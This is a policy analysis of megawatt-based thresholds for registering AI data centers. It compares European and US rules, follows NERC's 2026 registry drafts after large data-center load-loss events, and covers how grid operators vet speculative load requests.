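# Electrical Power Capacity as a Trigger for Registering AI Data Centers

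## Why register data centers by the megawatt

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies train and run AI models there. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use equal to one million watts. New data centers in the largest class have capacities of 100 to 1,000 MW, roughly the load of 80,000 to 800,000 American homes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

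A register of AI data centers is an official list that operators of large facilities must join. The law's drafters must define "large", and one way they can do so is to set a threshold in megawatts. This kind of rule, called a power trigger, requires registration once a facility's electrical capacity or demand reaches that threshold.

### What a register is for

A regulator with a register knows where large computing capacity is, who runs it and whom to ask about it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls this knowledge "visibility". If a law requires safety measures from anyone who trains a very capable model, the authorities can penalize a firm that ignores it only if they learn of the violation. Visibility also helps after an accident. If investigators can trace a harmful output to a particular model, they can go to the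 company whose machines run it and have the model shut down.

Executive Order 14110 imposed a version of this duty in the United States from October 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It required companies with a large computing cluster (a set of chips that works as a single system) to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Voluntary methods have produced little. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, ran a pilot survey of energy use at 50 data centers and received nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service. By April 2026 the agency was moving toward a mandatory national survey, according to TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026).

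Several American proposals start from electricity and water rather than from AI. Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act would have the EIA publish the ownership, energy use and water use of existing and proposed data centers, with fines of up to $1 million a day for operators who fail to report (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). *Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for finer detail, with separate figures for computing equipment, cooling, power delivery and AI work. The AI work would be split into training (the computation that produces a model) and inference (the computation that runs it for users).

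How well a power trigger works depends on why data centers are being registered. All of a data center's power use is relevant to concerns about household electricity bills, but only the power used by AI chips is relevant to concerns about powerful AI.

An operator who registers a data center gives the government information but doesn't have to wait for its consent, as a license would require. H.R. 9183, a bill in the US House, takes this approach. It would require AI data centers above 50 MW to send the Environmental Protection Agency a yearly report, and the agency could penalize an operator whose report was six months overdue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill would not require a permit to build or run the site. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would similarly give the government access to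 the most advanced AI models without the power to approve their release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime."

A registration rule can use a cruder test than a licensing rule because including the wrong data center does less harm. If a megawatt threshold covers a data center that does no AI work, the owner has to file some paperwork under a registration rule, while a licensing rule could delay construction.

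Registration still has drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's file on large computing sites would be commercially and strategically sensitive, and an attractive target for spies. Registration can also bring heavier duties. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, published draft criteria in April 2026 that would require "computational load entities" to register. This category covers data centers, AI facilities and cryptocurrency mines. *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe, says that new standards would follow, along with a substantial risk of federal enforcement.

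### From the grid connection to the chip

A megawatt figure means little without knowing where along the power supply it was measured. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of that supply. Electricity arrives from the utility at medium voltage, and a transformer steps it down to about 480 volts. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with converters that steadies the current and covers short interruptions. Diesel generators commonly provide backup for longer outages. Distribution units carry the power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Equipment in the rack converts it to direct current at about 48 volts, converters on the circuit board reduce that to around 12, and regulators beside the chip deliver roughly one volt. Newer designs distribute direct current at 800 volts and skip some of these stages.

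Conversion losses and computation both produce heat, and the cooling plant uses electricity to remove it. In one industry breakdown that the Congressional Research Service cites, servers use about 40% of a data center's electricity, storage and network equipment about 10%, and cooling 38 to 40%.

Some facilities also generate their own power, often with gas turbines, and that power may never pass through a utility's meter. The utility's figure for such a site can therefore be well below what the site uses. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes on-site generation as common at the largest sites, which often need more power than the local grid can spare.

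A megawatt is a rate of energy use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy used at that rate in one hour. The Congressional Research Service reports that eight graphics processors training a large model drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts and used 62 kilowatt-hours in eight hours, close to 7.92 times eight. If they had run for a month, their power draw would have stayed about the same while their energy use kept growing. A rule about the size of a facility therefore needs megawatts rather than megawatt-hours, which suit rules about bills or emissions.

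Even in megawatts, one building has several sizes. The facility in this table is invented.

| Term | What it measures | Invented facility |
|---|---|---|
| Connected load | The summed rating of the equipment wired to the supply, whether or not it all runs at once | 40 MW |
| Contracted capacity | The most power the facility may take under its agreement with the utility | 30 MW |
| Peak demand | The highest average draw over a short interval, often 15 minutes, in a billing period | 24 MW |
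| IT load | The power used by servers, storage and network equipment, without cooling and electrical losses | 20 MW |
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | The energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy used by its IT equipment; 1.0 would mean no overhead | 1.2 |

If the facility runs at its 24 MW peak for 24 hours, it uses 24 × 24 = 576 MWh. The IT equipment uses 20 × 24 = 480 MWh of that, so the PUE is 576 ÷ 480 = 1.2. Under a 25 MW trigger, the operator must register if the trigger is based on connected load or contracted capacity, but not if it is based on peak demand or IT load.

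Drafters don't always specify which measure of capacity they mean. A New York bill would cover data centers with "the capacity to consume" 5 MW or more "at any moment," which could mean the connected load or the contracted capacity. Uptime Institute (2026), a data center advisory body, criticizes the bill's definitions as imprecise and inconsistent.

### Why AI chips need so much power

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The Congressional Research Service gives the maximum rating of an advanced data center GPU as 350 to 700 watts, compared with 150 to 350 watts for the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. That is only about twice as much power per chip. The large power demand comes from the number of accelerators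 used together and how heavily they are used. Training spreads a single computation over thousands of chips and keeps them busy, with average utilization of 93% in the eight-processor measurement.

Sastry and colleagues estimate the power draw of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business had announced. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kW, so the cluster's 2,500 servers draw 25.5 MW, excluding networking, storage and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s. At 10.2 kW per server, those chips would draw about 13 MW, a difference that matters to anyone who derives a power threshold from a number of chips.

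AI sites have grown since early 2024, when Sastry and colleagues wrote of AI supercomputers that consumed "up to dozens of megawatts." *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026), a study of how projects wait for a grid connection, gives a range of 100 MW to 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) for each planned AI site of the largest class. ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organization, puts training clusters at 100 MW to several gigawatts, and inference clusters, which serve users, at anywhere from less than 1 MW to more than 100 MW. A threshold that covers every large training site will therefore miss much of the computing used for inference.

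A law could instead measure computing directly. Under a compute trigger, a facility must register once its chips reach a set number or a set total of operations per second.

- **Chip count:** the operator registers on reaching a given number of accelerators, which one proposed international agreement in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey sets as low as 16 H100s.
- **FLOP/s:** the operator adds up the floating-point operations per second that the chips can perform, always in a stated number format, because the same chip runs at different speeds in different formats.
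- **Network speed:** the rule asks how fast the chips exchange data with one another, since training the largest models requires fast links between them.

Sixteen H100s fill two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts. No power trigger could distinguish that load from an ordinary commercial customer's, so a register meant to include clusters this small would need one of the other tests.

### The case for power

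Operators know exactly which chips they own, but a regulator mostly has to rely on what they report. Sales records help only partly, because they can identify a chip's owner without showing where the chip is, and a register of facilities requires the location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a fuller search would locate more.

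A data center draws its electricity at a fixed site. A 100 MW facility needs transformers, cables and a grid connection sized for that load, and it releases heat that others can observe from outside. The utility records the supply so that it can plan the wires and bill the customer, and grid operators and permit offices keep records for their own purposes.

Much of that record exists before any chips arrive. A developer who wants a large supply of power files an interconnection request, which is an application to connect a new or larger load to the grid. Song and colleagues estimate that building a data center takes 18 to 36 months, while the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. How much warning a regulator gets depends on the region. They give lead times from planning to connection of ten years in Tokyo, seven in Virginia, two and a half in Dallas and two in Mumbai. In Dallas and Mumbai, the paperwork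 may be filed only shortly before construction starts.

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known argument that outsiders can see large computing sites. They call this detectability, one of four properties that in their view make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. An AI supercomputer holds tens of thousands of chips in a building that can cover several football fields. Construction can cost billions of dollars, and the builder must go through a complicated process to get permits and a power allocation. Sastry and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers exceeded 100 MW in 2023.

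Later work by Koopmanschap and Barten supports the earlier claim about size and suggests a lower limit of about 10 MW. They conclude that facilities at or above that size are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They admit that the figure rests on a single analysis.

Sastry and colleagues note that an operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial facility. Finding a data center also does not reveal which models run in it, or for whom, since most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. A register of facilities would often lead a regulator to the cloud company, which would then have to name its customer.

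Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware rather than AI supercomputers, which is their most important caution for a power trigger. They wrote that in February 2024, and AI's share has probably grown with the wave of AI construction since. The Congressional Research Service quotes an estimate from the same year that AI used 10 to 20% of data center energy, which also suggests that most data center computing was not for AI. Sastry and colleagues also recommend that regulators leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. A high enough megawatt threshold would exempt small sites, but it would still cover large non-AI ones.

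There are three main objections to a power trigger. First, the law would have to specify which megawatts count, and ESIG's *Historical and Modern Large Loads* reports, in the context of grid planning, that utilities receive applications for many more large loads than are likely to be built. Second, a regulator would have to distinguish AI computing from the cryptocurrency mines, conventional data centers, oil fields and hydrogen plants that NERC's *Large Loads FAQ* also lists as large loads. Third, a fixed number of megawatts would represent more computing over time if chips do more work per watt with each generation.

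## Megawatt thresholds already in law and what they were written for

Governments and grid bodies already use power thresholds to decide which facilities have legal duties. The thresholds range from 0.3 MW in Germany to 100 MW in a US executive order. Much of this variation is due to the rules' different purposes, which include saving energy, keeping computer services running, protecting the grid and speeding up data center construction. None of the rules in this table was written for AI safety.

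| Rule | Threshold | Quantity measured | Who must act | AI or computing test | Purpose | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Energy Efficiency Act | 0.3 MW | Rated connection capacity, without redundant supply | Data center operators | Data centers; no AI test | Energy efficiency | Took effect November 2023 |
| EU, Energy Efficiency Directive | 0.5 MW | Power demand of the installed IT equipment | Owners and operators | Data centers; no AI test | Energy efficiency | Reporting began in 2024 |
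| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 MW, or 10 MW for a company's own data center | Rated IT load | Data center operators | Data centers; no AI test | Cyber security | Introduced November 2025 |
| NERC registry criteria | 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or more | Total connected load | Site owners and operators | Site must "primarily" contain IT; AI is one listed use | Grid reliability | Proposed; needs federal approval |
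| H.R. 9183 (Barragán–Beyer) | Above 50 MW | Size of the AI data center | Operators | AI data centers only | Environmental reporting | House bill, 2026 |
| Texas SB 6 | 75 MW | Total load at a single site | Customers seeking a new or larger connection | None | Grid planning and reliability | Law since June 20, 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14318 | Above 100 MW | New load dedicated to AI work | Federal agencies | AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data generation | Faster permits | Issued July 2025 |

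Among state bills, Florida's SB 484 has a threshold of 50 MW, measured as a 15-minute peak at one location, and California's AB 1577 has one of 10 MW. The final wording and legal status of both are unconfirmed, as is the UK bill's progress since its introduction. It is also unconfirmed whether the 2026 federal bills for a data center moratorium define a data center in megawatts.

### Energy and cyber-security rules in Europe

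Article 12 of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive (2023) requires member states to make data centers report yearly if their installed IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators can withhold trade secrets, and data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. Under a 2024 regulation, the figures go into a European database. They include electricity and water use, waste heat and server capacity, but operators do not have to report a separate count of AI accelerators.

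The directive counts only the power used by IT equipment, so an inefficient cooling system cannot push a small data center over the 500 kW threshold. That threshold is very low by AI standards. At 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, 500 kW would run 49 servers, or 392 chips. A register with this threshold will mostly list ordinary data centers.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act has an even lower threshold, 300 kW of "non-redundant" rated connection capacity, which excludes a second supply line used only if the first fails. Operators report each year, and the federal government keeps their data in an efficiency register for data centers. Of the rules in the table, this is the closest to what a drafter of an AI register would want, since it combines an official list, a power trigger and a yearly update. But the register covers efficiency, so the government could use it to look up a site's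 waste heat but not to find out whether the site trains models.

The UK bill would bring data centers under the country's cyber-security rules for essential services, requiring operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents. As introduced, it applies to data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company runs the data center solely for its own business. The higher threshold makes sense for protecting essential services, because an outage at a private data center mostly affects its owner, while one at a shared data center can affect hundreds of customers. The distinction works badly for AI safety, because an AI company that built a cluster only to train its own models might qualify for the higher threshold, even though a safety regulator would care about that cluster at least as much as a rented one.

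### American rules on connections, reporting and permits

Texas SB 6 requires the state utility commission to write standards for new or larger connections to the state's main grid at sites whose total load would exceed 75 MW. The commission may choose a lower threshold. Customers must pay at least $100,000 for a study of the connection. They must also tell the utility about their backup generation and about similar requests they have made elsewhere that might lead them to drop this one. The rule on similar requests addresses developers' frequent practice of applying in several places for a data center they intend to build once.

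The 75 MW threshold in SB 6 came from the grid operator. Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, reports that the Texas commission approved it on May 15, 2025 for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. SB 6 put the same number into statute five weeks later. Neither rule distinguishes computing from other industry, which is appropriate for a rule about whether the grid can supply a customer. A 100 MW steel mill therefore has the same duties as a 100 MW data center.

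Two federal texts do single out AI. H.R. 9183, the bill from Representatives Barragán and Beyer, would apply its yearly environmental reporting only to AI data centers. Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed in July 2025, has the most specific AI test in the table. It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility needing more than 100 MW of new load "dedicated to" AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data generation. To speed up construction, the order directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews, open federal land and offer financial support to qualifying projects.

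A developer that wants a faster permit under that order has good reason to say that its 120 MW load is for AI. If the same definition triggered a duty to register, the developer would have reason to describe some of the load as general cloud computing to bring the AI portion below 100 MW. The definition may therefore fail in a register, even if it works for permitting.

Lawmakers concerned with AI safety have mostly set thresholds in computing operations rather than megawatts. Executive Order 14110 covered clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second, if fast networking linked the chips within one data center. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. The European and Californian thresholds apply to models and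 their developers, so neither produces a list of data centers.

### Why NERC wants data centers on its registry

The longest public record of a megawatt threshold under revision comes from NERC. Its reliability standards become enforceable in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC keeps a registry of the companies that must follow the standards, and until now those have mainly been companies that generate or transmit power or run the grid. The law has always given FERC jurisdiction over all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system, the high-voltage network and the large power plants that feed it. Even so, National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) describes FERC's current effort as possibly its first attempt to register a class of electricity consumers.

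The reason is how data centers respond to grid disturbances. A lightning strike or a broken line can make the voltage dip for a fraction of a second. Most customers barely notice, but a data center's protective equipment may disconnect the building from the grid to protect the servers, switching it to batteries and then diesel generators. If many data centers do this at once, power plants are suddenly generating far more electricity than customers are using. Frequency and voltage rise, and the higher voltage can cause more equipment to disconnect. Engineers call a facility's ability to stay connected through such a disturbance "ride-through".

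FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the commission acted because data centers and crypto mines can "change their demand almost instantly", according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

In 2024, a series of six faults, none longer than 66 milliseconds, led to the loss of about 1,500 MW of load, all of it at data centers, according to POWER Magazine. The grid's equipment worked correctly and did not disconnect any customers. The load went off because of the customers' own protection settings. Some 1,260 MW stayed on through the first two voltage dips, dropped on the third and did not return for hours.

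NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and published a paper on the risks of these loads in July 2025. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large loads, and NERC urged quick action in that proceeding. In March 2026 NERC told FERC that it would write registry criteria and a first set of standards by the end of the year.

### The April draft

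NERC published its first criteria on April 1. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) lists four conditions. A company would have to register as a "computational load entity" if:

- it used electricity for computing, or hosted customers who did
- it contributed to a total connected load of at least 20 MW
- it connected to the bulk power system at a single point, at 60 kilovolts (kV) or more
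- it hosted at least 1 MW of computing

The voltage condition works as a second size test, because small customers take power from local lines at lower voltages. According to a presentation by ERCOT (2026), NERC used the 1 MW condition to distinguish data centers from other loads with a trivial amount of computing equipment.

A fixed floor does this poorly at large industrial sites. A hypothetical steelworks that draws 200 MW and has a 2 MW server hall would appear to meet all four conditions, even though computing accounts for only 1% of its load.

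The April wording also applied to companies rather than buildings, which matters when several companies share a building. A tenant with 2 MW of servers in a 30 MW data center contributes to a connected load above 20 MW, so on a literal reading both the tenant and the landlord might have had to register. This could have been useful for an AI register, because the tenant might be the AI developer.

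### The July order and the loss of 3,800 MW

FERC agreed with NERC about the urgency but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines," so on July 16 it turned NERC's plan into an obligation. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directs NERC to file its first standards by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. FERC also expects the registry criteria by the December date. The order leaves the threshold to NERC and doesn't mention a number of megawatts.

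Six days later, at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, a fault on a 230 kV line in the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility, led about 3,800 MW of load to switch to backup power. The territory is in the region of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls the event the largest load transfer in PJM's history and lists similar events in July 2024 and February 2025.

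The load disconnected in two waves. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* quotes a Dominion director who said that data centers drawing 2,970 MW transferred first. This raised the voltage on the system, and another 1,099 MW disconnected in response, for a total of 4,069 MW. PJM, which runs one of the largest American grids, measured a somewhat smaller drop across its whole system, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The 3,779 MW lost without warning was nearly 4% of its total demand.

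PJM brought the balance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, where the standard allows thirty, and reported no significant effect on reliability, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). But the event gave NERC's work a reason for urgency that people outside the industry could understand. On August 13, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, wrote to the heads of the industry's companies, cited the PJM incident and asked them to help pass the new standards on the first ballot.

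The event is good evidence that large data centers need ride-through rules, but it had little to do with what their computers were doing. A data center full of payroll servers would have strained the grid just as much by disconnecting as one full of AI accelerators with the same load and protection settings.

### The August redraft: 50 MW and a test of what a site contains

NERC published new criteria on August 19. They replace the computational load entity with two kinds of registrant, the owner and the operator of a "computational load site". Brinckman gives the wording. A site is one or more buildings or installations at a single location that "primarily contains" information technology for any of these uses:

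- creating and delivering software
- training, deploying or delivering AI
- mining cryptocurrency
- other computing at a data center

The site's owner and operator must register if the site has a total connected load of at least 50 MW and gets its power through equipment connected to the bulk power system at 100 kV or more.

The new definition excludes steelworks because they do not primarily contain servers. It also closes a gap in the April draft, which referred to a connection at "a single point". The operator of a data center with two connections could have argued that neither reached the threshold. The August version uses the total load "from one or more points of connection".

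The definition also creates new questions. It gives no way to measure what a site primarily contains, which could mean most of the power, the floor area or the value of the equipment. The voltage wording is also unclear for a data center that takes its power at 34.5 kV from a nearby substation connected to the transmission network at 138 kV. Whether that data center is "supplied through" equipment connected at 100 kV could depend on how far back along the supply NERC looks.

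NERC (2026) says its revisions, which raised the threshold from 20 MW to 50 MW, respond to comments on the April draft, but it does not say who objected or to what. Brinckman, of the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, gives the figures behind the choice, drawn from NERC's surveys and from Aterio, a commercial data provider. US data centers had 41,827 MW of active load, and another 37,675 MW was projected by the end of 2027, for a total of 79,502 MW. A threshold of 50 MW and 100 kV would cover 68,228 MW, or 86% of the total. Raising the threshold to 75 MW would cut that to 63,960 MW, or 80%.

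These figures explain why NERC did not go as high as the 75 MW that Texas uses, but they explain less about why it dropped its April threshold of 20 MW, because they include no matching number for it. Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) cites an estimate that the April criteria would have captured 95% of grid-powered data centers. If that figure also refers to load, NERC gave up about nine percentage points of coverage. If it counts facilities, the two percentages cannot be compared, and the loss in the number of sites could be much larger, since small data centers are more common than large ones.

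Almost half of the total load did not yet exist in August 2026, so the 86% figure is partly a forecast of which projects will be built.

### What registered sites would have to do

Registration would bring three sets of duties, which Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, sets out from the August drafts.

The standard on connections and modeling, CLO-001, is the most relevant to an AI register. Grid planners would have to collect data from each site on how its equipment behaves during a disturbance, "the amount or percentage of information technology infrastructure", and that infrastructure's expected uses or behavior. Owners would update the data at least every 13 months, and sooner after a "qualified change", which each regional planning body would define.

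CLO-002 covers daily operations. Owners would supply the data that grid operators need for real-time monitoring, keep a working line of communication with them and follow their operating instructions. CLO-003 requires equipment with synchronized clocks that records what happens during a fault, so that investigators can reconstruct an event like the one in July.

Uptime Institute, which took part in the drafting, pushed for more detail on what the IT equipment is for and proposed that operators report it in five categories: standard and cloud computing; standard computing and AI inference on specialized non-GPU chips; GPU-based inference; high-performance computing; and AI training. Grid planners have reason to want this breakdown because different kinds of computing can place different demands on the supply, and an AI regulator would want almost the same list. The August drafts that Meier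 describes ask about expected uses in general terms and do not adopt the five categories.

Uptime Institute argued against tying "qualified change" to the IT equipment. Operators replace their servers every three to seven years, and Uptime Institute says most replacements don't change the building's electrical behavior. It wants NERC to look for changes at the point where the data center connects to the grid. That would be sensible for reliability, but a site whose electrical behavior stayed within the limits could then replace its general-purpose servers with AI accelerators and report nothing until its next regular update.

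### The ballot and the filing

The 50 MW threshold is in NERC's registry criteria, which are part of its Rules of Procedure. The public could comment on the criteria until September 18 but did not vote on them. Companies voted on the standards, in a first ballot from September 9 to 18.

The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). The threshold was still 50 MW at 100 kV, and the rules still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, which also covers a separate filing by PJM. The 50 MW threshold is not binding until FERC approves the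 criteria, which Brinckman's August timetable puts in the first quarter of 2027.

These first standards contain no requirement to ride through a disturbance, although the July event was a failure to do so. NERC has left that subject for its next phase. According to Meier's summary of the plan, basic questions are still open, including where to measure a site's performance, how to treat the cooling load, and whether existing sites should face different requirements from new ones. Anyone who writes a power trigger for AI will also have to answer the first two.

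On November 16, PJM separately asked FERC to approve a faster connection process and ride-through rules for large computational loads, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The proposal includes a registry of large loads that also starts at 50 MW. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that size thresholds are a common tool in six regional operators' proposals, but that there is no single national approach.

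### What an AI register can borrow

NERC's registry would give an AI regulator a useful start. Most of the largest sites in the country would have a named owner and operator, a confirmed grid connection and an equipment description that must be updated every 13 months. The regulator would not have to persuade companies to volunteer this information, but it would need a legal right to see it, because owners would send it to grid planners for reliability purposes. A law creating an AI register could explicitly grant that right.

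The 50 MW threshold is harder to reuse for AI regulation because it was chosen based on electrical load. NERC can leave out 14% of data center load if each omitted site is too small to disturb the grid, but that calculation does not measure how much AI computing those sites contain. For example, Sastry and colleagues put a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips at 25.5 MW. With cooling and electrical losses at a PUE of 1.2, it would need about 31 MW, which is above the 20 MW threshold in NERC's April draft but well below the 50 MW threshold in the August draft. The change may have been reasonable for the grid, but an AI regulator that copied it would exclude this cluster for a reason unrelated to AI.

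NERC applies its 50 MW threshold to connected load, while Florida's bill applies the same figure to 15-minute peak demand, so a site could be over NERC's threshold and under Florida's.

Data centers that generate all their own power are a larger gap. Grid rules don't need to cover a site with no grid connection, and NERC's definition excludes such sites whatever their size. A 300 MW AI cluster powered entirely by its own gas turbines would not pose the kind of risk that PJM saw in July, but it would be among the most important entries on an AI register.

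Rules about prices and water have similar limits. A utility's billing records show how big a customer is but not what it computes, because the utility does not need that information to send a bill. Water records are a weaker guide to computing, because two data centers with identical chips can use very different amounts of water if one evaporates it for cooling and the other recirculates it in a closed loop. Either kind of record could help a regulator find a building it did not know about, but the regulator would still need other information to decide whether the building belongs on the registry.

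*Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, asks FERC to have NERC write cyber and physical security standards for the computing loads on its grid registry. It would also offer faster grid connections to large sites that adopt strong security and can reduce their power use on request. Faster connections would give operators a reason to come forward, which a duty to register alone does not. However, the security standards would apply to every computing load on the registry, including cryptocurrency mines, and would miss any AI cluster too small or too isolated to be on it.

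## Choosing which megawatts to count: requested, contracted, installed or drawn

A campus's connected load, contracted capacity and peak demand can all differ, and these figures also change as the project moves from application to operation. The developer may request more power than it contracts for, and the grid operator often allows the campus to draw power in phases. The campus can therefore reach a 50 MW threshold years earlier under one definition than under another.

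### Requests far exceed what exists

Texas publishes figures for each stage. In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) was tracking 445.8 gigawatts (GW) of applications from large loads, which in Texas are sites of at least 75 MW. Data centers account for roughly nine-tenths of the pipeline, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

| Stage, April 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
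| Studies under review | 93.7 |
| Planning requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 |
| Operating, counted at each site's all-time peak | 5.9 |

The operating sites make up 1.3% of the total. The applications run to 2033 and many of the projects are still early, so this share is not a failure rate. But a register based on requests would have listed almost 50 times the load that ERCOT had cleared to connect.

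Some of the excess comes from duplicate applications, which SB 6 requires customers to disclose, and some from speculative projects, which may have land and an announced size but no financing or committed customer. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues), a forecasting study by the consultancy DNV and ERCOT staff, found that the utilities' request log included many large projects due between 2027 and 2032. Most lacked the identifying information the team needed to check them. A regulator who registered such projects would record their requested capacity but have no site to inspect.

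A signed agreement is better evidence, though it can still be signed years before the data center is built. In Virginia, Dominion had more than 48 GW of contracted data center load in December 2025 and had added over 5 GW by August, according to Oladimeji (2026) in *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity*. Dominion's record peak demand across all customers was 24.678 GW, according to JoJack (2026) in *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*. Most of the contracted load therefore cannot be running yet.

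Virginia's legislature has required the State Corporation Commission to report every year on all electric service agreements "or equivalent contracted demand" with data centers, according to National Law Review. The first report was due by October 1, 2026. Because the law calls for aggregated data, the report can show how much power the industry has contracted for, but a regulator could not use it to identify campuses that exceed 50 MW.

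### Discounting the requests or vetting them

Grid planners also need to know how much of this load is real, and they have tried two methods. One is to apply a discount based on past projects. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) made three adjustments to the figures that utilities supplied:

- It moved every start date back by 180 days, the average delay for projects due in 2022 to 2024.
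- It cut data centers other than crypto mines to 49.8% of their requested load, because sites that opened in those years had peaked at that share on average.
- It cut projects without a signed agreement to 55.4%. A utility officer had vouched for these projects in a letter, and 55.4% of those due in 2024 had energized.

A 100 MW data center with only an officer's letter would therefore add 100 × 0.498 × 0.554, or about 28 MW, to the forecast. This discount is reasonable for estimating a total, but it doesn't help a register, which lists individual sites. The project will either open at some size larger than 28 MW or not open at all, and the discount doesn't predict which.

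The other method is to examine projects one by one. ERCOT's preliminary 2026 forecast, compiled from utility data, reached 367,790 MW for 2032. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state utility commission a choice between applying a new discount, based on how many computing loads due by March 1, 2026 had energized, and counting the projects that qualified for "Batch Zero", a one-time study of large loads that meet set criteria. The commission chose Batch Zero in June. ERCOT (2026) expected more than 100 GW of the roughly 450 GW requested to qualify for study, so the criteria alone would defer about three-quarters of the load.

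In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers moving through the process. ERCOT (2026) set out the documents that could support each claim a developer had made:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Control of the site | Deed, lease, purchase agreement or option |
| Orders for equipment with long delivery times | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
| A customer for the power | Electric service agreement, or a binding contract with the customer |
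| Construction under way | Contracts with the general contractor and substation contractor |
| Financial security | Letter of credit or bank statement |
| Links to affiliated companies | Organization chart and ownership documents |

The original rules had required only a declaration from the developer for several of these claims. ERCOT planned to inspect certain sites that were due to energize soon, and to disqualify any project that failed verification or did not respond. The results were due on December 10.

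An AI regulator could use almost the same list to decide when a planned campus is real enough to register. However, the eligibility check covers only sites of 75 MW or more. ERCOT counted another 157 data centers and crypto mines between 25 and 75 MW that had not yet energized, totaling 8,766 MW. They average 56 MW, so many probably exceed 50 MW. ERCOT is asking these sites for information in a separate review of their effects on communities, but it isn't checking in the same way whether the projects are genuine.

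PJM has no queue of load requests and relies on utilities to submit expected additions to its forecast. Under its 2026 guidelines, PJM looks for "firm" commitments in the near-term years, such as an obligation to take electric service or a commitment to construction (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). It treats later projects as non-firm. Utilities also had to ask their large customers whether they were duplicating requests elsewhere. A register could likewise require an entry only once a commitment is firm.

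Even a firm project can change. The US Department of Energy told FERC in October that it wanted a way to continuously track whether a project "enters into service ... or is delayed, reduced, or cancelled", according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. The department wanted to assign the cost of new power plants to the right customers. A register needs the same updates, or it will keep listing campuses that developers have abandoned.

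### Sites that are running draw about half of what they may

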